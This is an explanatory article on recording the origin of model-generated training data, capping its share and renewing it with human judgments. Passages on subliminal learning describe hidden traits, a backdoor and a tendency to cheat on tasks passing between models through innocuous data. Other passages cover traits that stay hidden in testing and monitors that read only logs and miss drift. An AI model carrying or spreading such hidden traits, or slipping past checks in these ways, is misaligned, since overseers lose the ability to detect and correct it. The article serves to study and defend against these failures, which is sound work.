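# Tracking the origin of AI-generated training data and renewing it with human judgments

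## How one model's outputs become the next model's training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on examples, and since the early 2020s earlier models have supplied a growing share of these. An earlier model may write the questions the new one practises on, write the answers it imitates, or pick which of two answers it should learn to favour. In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models, Lambert defines *synthetic data* broadly, as any training data generated at least partly by another AI model. When developers repeat the process, each model in the series is called a *generation* and is trained partly on text or judgments from its predecessors.

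Training a model on an earlier model's outputs raises a problem for AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. If the earlier model has a mistaken standard for what makes an answer good, its successors can learn the same mistake. Developers could counter this by recording where each training example came from, limiting the share that models produced, collecting new human judgments for every generation, and having people re-check a sample of the judgments that models make.

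### The stages of training

Training starts with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing models already contribute to this stage. Filters can remove up to 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the makers of some collections, such as Nemotron-CC, replace part of the discarded text with model-written text. Models also do some of the filtering. For Llama 3, Meta used existing language models to grade the quality of documents.

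A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches it to answer them using *instruction data*, which pairs prompts with answers to imitate. People can write both the prompts and the answers, as they did for Dolly-15k, a dataset from the company Databricks. A model can also write either or both. Stanford trained Alpaca in 2023 on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. GPT-3.5 had itself been fine-tuned on instruction data, so Alpaca was the second model in a chain.

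*Preference training* comes last. It uses *preference data*, which consists of a prompt, two or more answers, and a record of which answer a person or model judged better. In the standard set-up, a model writes the answers even when people choose between them. A model can also write the prompts and make the choice.

### Human feedback and AI feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, typically tens of thousands of them. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model* or preference model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a formula from Bradley and Terry ties scores to choices:

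P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88% that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the method assumes that raters can recognise a good answer and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.

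*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) keeps this process but replaces some or all of the human raters with an *AI judge*, a language model that follows written instructions. The judge and the model being trained may come from the same starting model.

The first large case was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels for harm. People wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. In the first stage, a model answered a provocative prompt, then four times criticised its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model read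 both, labelled (A) and (B), along with one principle. The probabilities it assigned to the two letters became the preference label.

Models were already producing much of the training data. Of the 182,831 provocative prompts, people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote 140,335. The researchers trained the preference model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so 57% of the labels came from AI. For reinforcement learning, they added nearly a million more model-written prompts, which raised the model-written share of prompts to about 86%.

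Crowdworkers found models trained with this method significantly less harmful than models trained on human feedback. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant trained on their choices became evasive. Too much training on AI feedback instead made the model overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies.

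Since then, synthetic data has replaced human data more in some uses than in others. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert judges that it has largely replaced human-written instruction data, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because models now write better answers at scale than most people can. For preference data, academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably to human ones, but the leading companies still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and settle the correct answers.

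Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are high-noise and low-bias, and AI labels the reverse. The difference matters because more data cures only noise. If every label carries the same bias b and an independent random error with variance σ², the average of n labels has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. A hundred times as many labels cut the second term a hundredfold and leave b² where it was. Cheap AI feedback in bulk therefore yields a very precise estimate of whatever the judge favours. (The evasive assistant is a reminder that human bias is not zero either.)

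### One value error across two generations

A *value error* is a systematic gap between what a model favours and what people would endorse after careful thought. Suppose an AI judge overrates moral arguments that sound confident. When it compares a hedged but sound argument about breaking a promise with a confident but mistaken one, it too often picks the confident one. The error could then pass to the next model as follows.

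1. Developers use this judge to label preference data for the next model. Confident, mistaken arguments win more comparisons than they should.
2. The reward model learns from those labels to score confident wording highly, and reinforcement learning makes the new model argue confidently whether or not it is right.
3. The new model takes over as judge. If it has also learned to treat confidence as a mark of a good argument, it labels the third model's data with the same leaning.

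Comparing the two judges would not expose the fault, since they would agree with each other.

The starting point is realistic. AI judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Wu and Aji that AI judges prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones.

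*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tests the second step fairly directly. A small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, argued 156 dilemmas from classic literature and judged its own arguments. For each prompt, it wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments, and training then favoured the winners. The judge rewarded words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style measured. The model's use of them rose by about one standard deviation between its first and second pass through the dilemmas. On a separate test of everyday advice, hedged replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Accuracy in identifying the morals of fables also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%. This loss of accuracy is small, and the model also used "may" and "might" more often, so this case is milder than the imagined one.

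When the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, its choice matched human raters' preference 78.5% of the time. Raters' scores for the quality of the arguments did not match the soundness of the moral judgments.

The third step has weaker support. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the same model as writer and judge, so training also changed the judge, and they tested it again afterwards. On pairs that both versions could settle, it agreed with the human raters about as often as before (82.2% against 82.4%), but it had become less consistent, leaving 47.3% of all pairs unsettled, up from 33.5%. The test covered one small model and only argument quality, so it remains unclear whether such a leaning grows, holds or fades when a model becomes the next judge. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) think it could be reinforced where developers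 revise a judge using outputs that it selected earlier.

Using a judge model from another company may not stop errors from passing from one model to the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

### The difference from model collapse

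Much of the research on synthetic data concerns another failure, *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as a decline in generative models' performance as developers train successive models on more and more AI-generated data. Rare facts and styles become scarcer and small mistakes build up. Researchers look for collapse by measuring quality and diversity, which may not reveal an error in a model's values. A model can write fluent, varied and factually accurate arguments for both sides of a question and still rank the wrong side first. In the Gemma experiment, the model's verdicts even became more consistent, a common sign of quality. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. Gong and colleagues point out that collapse is not necessarily a safety failure. For example, a model may lose a rare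 dialect without its values getting worse.

Collapse and value errors also need different remedies. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid collapse by mixing in human data, using diverse teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering strictly for quality. But strict filtering could make a value error worse. If the filter is the judge that scores confident arguments higher, stricter filtering removes more of the hedged ones.

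Social bias belongs to both problems, because it can be a distortion of the data and a fault in what a model favours. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes two ways it might build up. In one set-up, every round of training restarts from a model trained on human data, so only the newly generated text can carry a bias forward. In the other, training continues from the previous round's model, so the bias can also persist in the model's parameters, even after the researchers discard the old text. An inherited bias need not be permanent, however. Theoretical results in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) suggest that broader data can still improve later models when earlier ones learned from imperfect data.

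### Where the four safeguards come from

A *provenance record* states who or what produced each part of a training example, when and how. The idea comes from dataset documentation and predates the boom in synthetic data. Bender and Friedman proposed "data statements" in 2018, and Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets". Ziems and colleagues credit Scheuerman and colleagues with the argument that such documents should also cover what happens to the data later, including synthetic additions. In the example above, a record would show which judge labelled each comparison, so once somebody had found the fault by other means, they would know which labels to distrust. Gong and colleagues also want provenance to help determine whether two descendants with the same flaw inherited it or acquired it separately, which requires both a trace of the data and independent tests of each model.

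The proposal to cap the *synthetic share*, the fraction of a training set that is synthetic, came from research on model collapse. Seddik and colleagues, in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), concluded that there should be considerably less generated data than original data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) suggests a ceiling of about 25–30%. It also puts constitutional AI at roughly 20% synthetic, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own counts, where AI judges supplied 57% of the comparisons. A cap means little unless its author specifies what to count. The case for using a cap to prevent collapse is also disputed, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found no collapse when synthetic data was added to real data instead of replacing it. Using a cap to prevent value errors stretches an argument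 that was originally about quality and diversity.

*Human re-anchoring* means adding newly collected human judgments at set intervals to bring a series of models back towards what people prefer. Anthropic practised something close to it before constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues recall that in their earlier work they found it valuable to keep updating the preference model with human comparisons of the assistant's latest answers. They then proposed to automate those rounds with AI feedback, which would remove the regular human input. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left it to future work to study adding new real data in each round and having humans filter generated data. There is some evidence that old judgments become outdated. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers selected AI-written research ideas to match an earlier snapshot of human ratings. The new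 ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the rating of an unchanged human-written idea had risen by 0.44 points over the same period, and no gain remained after the researchers corrected for that drift.

The fourth safeguard is the *audit sample*, a random draw of AI-labelled examples that people label again to estimate the AI judge's error. Ziems and colleagues call human validation and auditing of synthetic data essential, and propose that annotators and experts flag problems so that developers can correct how they generate it. Lambert describes a related practice in which developers send difficult comparisons to people and leave the rest to AI. This is a poor substitute for an audit because a judge biased towards confident arguments may classify comparisons it gets wrong as easy. People would then never review those errors, whereas a large enough random sample would catch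 some of them.

No published proposal appears to combine all four. Li, Liu and colleagues come closest in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). They argue that wherever errors can compound, information tied to the intended goal has to re-enter from outside the system. In training, this means deciding which original or authenticated data to keep. They recommend periodic audits for tasks where people can check only samples. They do not limit the share of synthetic data or ask for a record of every example's origin.

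Their proof starts with two runs of a system that leave identical internal records, although only one run has drifted from its goal. A monitor that reads only the record must return the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them. The same problem arises with the confident judge. A log of consistent AI labels looks the same whether or not people would endorse those labels, so a second AI judge that reads only that log cannot tell whether they would.

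## Recording where each training example came from

When developers discover that an AI judge is faulty, they need to find every label it gave and everything they later built from those labels. This requires a provenance record for every example, with a separate entry for each part of the example.

### The fields of a provenance record

A record for one invented comparison in a preference dataset might look like this:

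| Field | What it states | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt origin | The person, model or script that wrote the prompt | User of a help forum |
| Answer origins | For each answer, the model version, the base model it grew from and its system prompt | A and B: assistant 2.0, base model K, default system prompt |
| Label origin | The person or AI judge that chose between the answers | AI judge 1.3 |
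| Judge instructions | The exact principles or scoring guide the judge received | Principle 7, third edition |
| Annotator pool | Who the human raters were and how the developer recruited them | None |
| Dates | When each part came into being | Answers 3 March, label 9 March |
| Selection | The filter or model that kept this example and dropped others | Quality filter 5 |
| Edits | Later changes and who made them | Script removed a phone number |
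| Parent examples | Any earlier examples that this one derives from | None |

Marking each example only as "human" or "synthetic" would be simpler, but it would lose information about who produced each part. A comparison has four parts (the prompt, two answers and the label), and either a person or a model could have produced each, so the two marks would have to cover 16 combinations. Suppose a model wrote both answers and a person picked the better one. If the developer marks the comparison "human", the record doesn't show how the model limited the person's choice. When both answers are confident and mistaken, for example, the person can't choose a hedged one. If the developer marks it "synthetic", anyone who later removes AI judgments will also discard a human judgment.

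The flag also makes it unclear how much of a dataset is synthetic. In Anthropic's constitutional AI experiment, AI supplied 57% of the preference labels, but models also wrote the answers being compared. The dataset is therefore either 57% or about 100% synthetic, depending on whether the flag describes the labels or the answers.

The record for each training example should include the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, as well as its version number, because the same model can write quite different data under another prompt. An AI judge's instructions should be recorded too. Anthropic gave its judge one of 16 principles with each comparison. If all 16 came up equally often, a badly worded principle would affect about 11,400 of the 182,831 AI labels, and a developer who had recorded the principle used for each label could withdraw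 only those.

"Human" is also a broad category. According to Ziems and colleagues, Peking University had 28 internal annotators label PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, while more than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations. Of those volunteers, 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. If the raters in one group turn out to miss the same problems, the developer needs to know which labels came from them. The date of each label matters because people's standards change over time.

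Developers can also protect records against tampering. *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide from the research organisation RAND, lists digital signatures and hashes among the ways to verify a document. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Neither tool shows that the original entry was true.

### Tracing a faulty judge's labels

The parent entries link separate records into a *lineage graph*, with arrows from each example, dataset or model to whatever developers made with it. To withdraw a judge's labels, a developer follows the arrows from the judge.

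Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 110,000 comparisons between model-written answers. People labelled 40,000 of them, and the AI judge that overrates confidence labelled 60,000. The other 10,000 are model-written paraphrases of the judge's comparisons, with the original labels. The developer uses the reward model to train a new assistant, which then writes 50,000 answers for the next generation's instruction data. Months later, people find the judge's fault during a check.

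1. A search of the label field finds the 60,000 comparisons that the judge labelled.
2. The parent entries lead from there to the 10,000 paraphrased copies. A search for the judge's name could miss these, because the judge never saw them.
3. The developer strips the labels from all 70,000 comparisons but keeps the prompts and answers, which the judge did not write. People or a better judge can label them again.
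4. The reward model learned from the suspect labels, so the developer retrains it. The assistant has to go back to a copy saved before preference training, since deleting data does not change a model that has already learned from it.
5. The developer sets aside the assistant's 50,000 answers until someone has tested them or the retrained assistant has written new ones.

A "human or synthetic" flag would have been useless here, since models wrote the answers in all 110,000 comparisons.

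Withdrawing the assistant's answers is much cruder than withdrawing the labels, because every answer depends on the whole reward model. No record can show which answers would have been different with better labels, so the developer has to suspect all of them. After several generations, nearly everything in a company's datasets might descend from the faulty judge in this sense. The graph shows that a connection exists, but not how strong it is.

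### Dataset audits and documentation standards

Earlier audits traced whole datasets, often for legal reasons. Starting in 2023, Longpre and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative audited popular fine-tuning datasets to find out who made them and which licences governed their use.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, mapped how datasets descend from one another, starting with 83 influential datasets for fine-tuning and preference training. AI agents read each dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, and the papers, code repositories and blog posts it linked to. For each source, the agents recorded the type of derivation (distillation, for example), the supporting evidence and a confidence score. They discarded any supposed source newer than the dataset built on it, sent doubtful cases to human experts, and repeated the search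 for each source. The resulting graph contained 430 datasets and 971 links. Chains were longest in mathematics, with an average depth of 2.92, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose data.

Some faults had spread far down these chains. Nineteen datasets contained questions from benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark. These questions came from upstream sources, not directly from the benchmark. In another dataset, open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the content was redundant because the same source had been included by more than one route.

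Mistaken preference labels could spread in the same way, but a developer could not use this graph to find the labels a faulty judge produced, because it has nodes for datasets but not for the models that wrote or judged them. The agents can also recover only what somebody wrote down, and Li and colleagues found that this documentation was scattered and rarely in a standard form. A missing entry can affect many later datasets because few developers still create data entirely from scratch, as *OpenDataArena* (2025) points out.

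Datasheets and data statements are standard forms that describe a dataset as a whole. RAND also lists the CycloneDX machine-learning bill of materials, an inventory of the components that go into a model. These documents can show that a model produced some of the labels, but developers can identify the labels from one version of a judge only if they also keep a record for each example.

### A small case: HiveTraceGuard-Pro

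Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, published a fairly detailed account of where their training data came from. Their model is a small safety filter that classifies Russian and English messages as safe or unsafe, and they trained it on 464,092 rows. They counted several kinds of synthetic or altered data separately:

| Kind of row | Rows | Share | What the developers know about its origin |
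|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the team generated with language models | 5,300 | 1.14% | Models and sampling settings |
| Existing rows that scripts disguised, for example with swapped letters | 47,421 | 10.2% | Source of the original row, whose label the new row inherits |
| Harmful requests wrapped in "jailbreak" templates meant to get past safety rules | 19,398 | 4.2% | Template collections used; label inherited from the original request |
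| Rows that came from other datasets already tagged as synthetic | about 38,000 | about 8% | No generator named |

The team's own model-written text makes up 1.14% of the data. Adding the synthetic rows from other datasets raises the share to about 9%, and adding every disguised or wrapped row raises it to about 24%. The 24% figure would overstate AI influence, because a script that swaps letters adds no model's judgment. Keeping the transformed rows separate is still useful because if an original label is wrong, every row that inherited it is wrong too, and the source entry on each disguised row helps the team find them.

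Most of the weaknesses come from the source data. About 38,000 rows don't name a generator, so nobody could withdraw them in the way described above. The team also took most labels from existing datasets without having people recheck them, so it has no figures of its own on how often raters agree. The breakdown by individual source covers an earlier version with 424,040 rows, and the team did not recompute it for the released version.

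A dataset's origin can get lost. For example, Oblakov and colleagues list a dataset called alpaca-cleaned-ru under "RU human instructions" and give its type as "real". The name suggests a Russian version of Alpaca, whose answers came from GPT-3.5. If so, a model's answers are listed as human.

### Why inspecting the data is not enough

Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that developers cannot rely on reading the examples to catch a mistaken value, so they still need the records. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have no visible connection to the trait.

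Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They gave a *teacher* model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed responses that mentioned the trait, then trained a *student* on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model and never saw the system prompt. After training, it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

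Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. An AI judge scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for fidelity, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words related to the animal. A second judge rejected about 2% of the rest. The researchers trained one student model on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases by the same teacher without the animal prompt.

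The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students still chose that animal more often, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A human reviewer of the dolphin dataset would find accurate paraphrases of insults, even though a model trained on them would choose dolphins more often.

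Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but a shared starting point seems to matter. When a student learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers, its parameters shift toward the teacher's, and it may pick up the teacher's preference as well. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this: if the student and teacher start from identical parameters, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. Transfer between different base models is weaker and less consistent, so a provenance record should name the base model behind each generator.

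A model can even pass on a bias through text it did not write. In a method called logit-linear selection, a teacher scores existing preference pairs, each with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B:

w = [log P(A | s) − log P(B | s)] − [log P(A) − log P(B)]

P is the probability that the teacher gives an answer to the prompt, and s is a system prompt such as "You really love owls." The score is high when the system prompt increases the teacher's preference for A over B. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) selected high-scoring pairs from collections such as Stack Exchange, where people write the answers. Students trained on these pairs could acquire the preference for owls, depending on the training settings. A record of who wrote the answers and labels would have listed only people, so the record also needs an entry for how the pairs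 were selected.

#### How robust the effect is

Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters for real training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* limits how many independent ways it can change the model. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all of the model's parameters. The trait also depended on context. A student trained with the model's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

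Feng and colleagues corrected part of this by tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank. With separate tuning, the lowest ranks transferred the bias most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. But with 500,000 different sequences, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples.

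The effect still depends on context, but the correction makes the earlier result less reassuring because developers often train on large synthetic datasets. It also means that a dataset can appear harmless in a small test and then pass on a bias when a developer uses more of it or trains differently.

Most of these studies use harmless preferences, and the evidence on more serious traits is mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method, which uses a system-prompted teacher, transferred a simple preference in only one of four models and failed for the statement "AI is superior to humans". *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred more complex behaviour, including a hidden backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks, but the results were sensitive to the exact set-up. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that, even without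 subliminal learning, training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

#### Ten generations of owls

The experiments so far involve one teacher and one student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, continued the chain for ten generations. They trained a first model on text about loving owls, had it continue number sequences, and kept only responses made up of digits and punctuation. Each later model was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on the previous model's numbers and no text about owls.

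That model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student, then declined slowly to 21.1% in the tenth. These rates come from only three chains, and the researchers had picked two of the starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so other chains may behave differently. Still, a developer who removed only the first model's direct outputs would have left the trait in its descendants.

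Testing the models might not have revealed the trait. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. Vo and colleagues then measured how each model's internal activity differed from the original model's and added that difference to the original, which then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt. The tenth-generation models still had the trait, but it didn't appear when they were tested without the system prompt. This is another reason the record should include the system prompt.

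Gisler and colleagues think that tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data could still work where inspecting content fails. Developers could use the provenance record to identify which model to test and, if that model fails, which data to withdraw. They can keep this record before anyone suspects a problem, but other defences require more knowledge. One adds the system prompt that produces a trait to the training examples, so that the student does not learn to show the trait without the prompt. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing preventive methods of this sort require developers to know which trait is being passed on.

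### Recovering missing records

For data that already lacks a record, developers can try to infer its origin afterwards.

A text detector estimates whether a model wrote a passage, using regularities in vocabulary, structure and meaning. Even a fairly accurate detector makes many mistakes when most of the text is human. Suppose models wrote 10,000 of a dataset's 100,000 passages. A detector that catches 90% of model-written text and wrongly flags 5% of human text would find 9,000 of the synthetic passages and miss 1,000. It would also flag 4,500 human passages, so a third of the passages it flagged would be human. If developers deleted everything it flagged, they would lose the work of people whose writing resembles a model's.

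A detector would not help with preference labels. A label may be a single letter, A or B, which looks the same whether a person or an AI judge chose it. This is a serious gap when tracing value errors, because the label is the part of the example that records a preference.

A watermark offers stronger evidence if the generating model used one. The model's developer makes certain words or word pieces slightly more likely as the model writes, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that the pattern carries over into a model fine-tuned on watermarked text. According to Vo and colleagues, the trace is too weak for standard detectors, but a purpose-built test can find it with a provable limit on the rate of false alarms. The test doesn't cover data from models that used no watermark, and a single A or B is too short to carry one.

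*Synthetic artifact auditing* looks for traces of synthetic data in a finished product. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, developed it for cases in which the owner keeps the training data secret, partly to help check compliance with disclosure laws such as California's AB 2013. For a text classifier, it works as follows:

1. The auditor trains some reference classifiers on human-written data and others on data that is partly or wholly synthetic.
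2. All of them classify the same set of model-written texts. Those that trained on synthetic data tend to be more confident about these texts.
3. The auditor chooses the confidence threshold that best separates the two groups.
4. The classifier under investigation receives the same texts. If its average confidence is above the threshold, the auditor concludes that synthetic data went into its training.

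With 200 queries, the method correctly judged 86.8% of classifiers and 88.0% of text generators. A related method for statistical charts had an error rate of 3.4%. The targets were small models fine-tuned for one task, such as sorting news or summarising text, and Wu and colleagues explicitly excluded large language models. The audit also gives only one yes-or-no result per model, which is of little use to a developer who needs to know which 60,000 labels to remove.

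These methods can help check a record made at the time, for instance by finding a watermark in text that a supplier has described as human-written, but none of them comes close to replacing that record.

### Correct records of wrong labels

A record is only as reliable as the person who fills it in. An annotator who secretly asks a chatbot for the answer will still appear in the record as a human rater. Even a completely accurate record doesn't show whether the example's content is correct.

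The judge that favors confident arguments might label two comparisons on the same day, under the same principle. In the first, the confident argument is sound, and the judge picks it. In the second, the sound argument is hedged, and the judge picks the confident one instead. Both records accurately list the same judge, date and principle for the label, even though the second label is wrong.

Origin is a poor guide to quality in other ways too. Human labels made Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive, and a developer who discarded instruction data just because a model wrote it would often make the next model worse.

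## Limiting the share of model-generated data

A cap on the synthetic share of training data could help before anyone has found a fault, whereas a provenance record helps afterward. If people supply a guaranteed part of every training set, their judgments should limit the errors that models pass to each other. However, most research on caps measures the quality and variety of a model's output, so applying the results to values takes some care.

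### What a cap can count

Suppose a developer has 80,000 answers written by people, averaging 100 tokens each, and 20,000 written by a model, averaging 900. The model wrote 20% of the examples but about 69% of the tokens. If the developer trained on each human answer three times and each synthetic answer once, human answers would supply 24 million of the 42 million training tokens, and the synthetic share would fall to about 43%. A 30% cap on synthetic data would allow this dataset if the share were measured in examples, but not if it were measured in tokens, with or without the repetition.

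The 43% figure refers to *training weight*, the influence each source has on the finished model. Developers can adjust this weight by repeating examples or by penalising errors on some examples more than on others. Theorems about mixing often concern this weight, whereas the 25–30% ceiling in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* refers to the proportion of examples.

Some examples combine human-written and model-generated text. In one set-up of *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, a model received the first 30 tokens of each human-written biography and wrote the rest. Every example was partly synthetic, although the model wrote only about 52% of the text.

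Preference labels are the hardest kind of model-generated data to limit. Each label can be as short as one letter, so an AI judge could supply every label in a dataset while adding almost nothing to the token count. A cap on the share of model-generated tokens in the whole training set would not restrict the judge.

Developers can enforce a cap only if they know which examples are synthetic. Where records are missing, they could run a detector and discard whatever looks model-written. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculate how this filtering changes the mixture. Suppose people wrote 10% of the incoming text, and the detector keeps 90% of human text and 20% of synthetic text. The human share then rises to a third. As models write more like people, detectors get worse at telling the two kinds of text apart, and the gain shrinks.

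### Replacing, accumulating and renewing data

The effect of a given share also depends on what happens to the data between generations.

In the harshest setup, each model's output replaces all earlier data. Shumailov and colleagues first described model collapse in 2023 using series of models trained this way. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) recounts a simple version of the 2023 argument. Someone fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to a sample of real data, draws a new sample from the fitted curve, fits another curve to that sample, and repeats the process. Because each sample is finite, it tends to miss rare values. Over many rounds, the fitted spread shrinks to zero and the average drifts away from the true one.

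Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a model's error stays within a fixed limit if each round's synthetic data are added to the earlier data instead of replacing them. Bakshi and Chakraborty compare the two approaches in a simplified language model with n new examples per round. The long-run error is n times the first model's error if data are replaced, but at most about 2.6 times the first model's error if they accumulate.

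Accumulation keeps error bounded even as the human share of the data falls towards zero. After nine synthetic rounds, each as large as the original dataset, only 10% of the data is human. A cap on the synthetic share would have forbidden this set-up. For value errors, accumulation has a drawback that these models leave out. A faulty judge's old labels also stay in the dataset unless somebody uses the provenance record to remove them.

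Later models do not improve much on the first under either regime. He and colleagues explain that every synthetic example derives from one fixed batch of real data, so the examples together cannot contain more information than that batch.

That changes when people supply new data in every round. For this third regime, Bakshi and Chakraborty prove the following rule:

R_t = (n₀ / n_t) · R₀ + ((n_t − 1) / n_t) · (1 − α_t)² · R_(t−1)

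R_t is the expected squared error of the model in round t, n_t is the size of its training set, and α_t is the share of new human data. The first term is new sampling error, which shrinks as the training set grows. The second is error inherited from the previous model, which human data reduces. With large training sets of constant size, the error settles at about five times the first model's if 10% of the data is human, and at 1.33 times if half of it is.

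If the training sets keep growing, the error falls to zero for any constant share of human data, even 1%. The share can also decline towards zero if the datasets grow fast enough. This result rests on strong assumptions, although taken at face value it leaves little reason for a strict cap on model-generated data. The language model is a table of next-word probabilities for one context, and the human data are independent draws from a true distribution that never changes.

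### How much weight to give real data

The rule above treats all examples alike. He et al. asked what a developer could gain by knowing which examples are synthetic and weighting them differently. In their set-up, each round brings n new real examples and m synthetic ones from the latest model, and the developer gives the real data a total weight of w.

Avoiding collapse takes very little real data. In estimating the spread of a normal distribution, the long-run error becomes infinite only if w is at or below 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)). With m = 100 synthetic examples per round, this threshold is about 1%, and it falls as m grows.

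The weight that minimises the long-run error is much higher. With k = n/m, it is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

The table applies this formula to three mixtures. The last two columns give the long-run error as a multiple of the error of a model trained only on the newest real data.

| Synthetic examples per real example | Real data's weight if every example counts equally | Best weight for real data | Error with equal counting | Error with best weight |
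|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 20% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 9% | 27% | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Each real example should always count for more than each synthetic one, which is a reason to record where each example came from. The formula doesn't support a fixed cap on the share of synthetic data. A developer with ten synthetic examples for every real one should give the synthetic data 73% of the weight, and adding more synthetic data reduces the error further if it is weighted correctly.

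Synthetic data help in this set-up because the developer has to discard each batch of real data after use, for instance to comply with a privacy law that limits how long a company may store it. The previous model retains some information about the discarded batches. A developer who could keep every batch would do better to train on all the real data together. The result also assumes that the statistical model has the right form and that the real data are unbiased.

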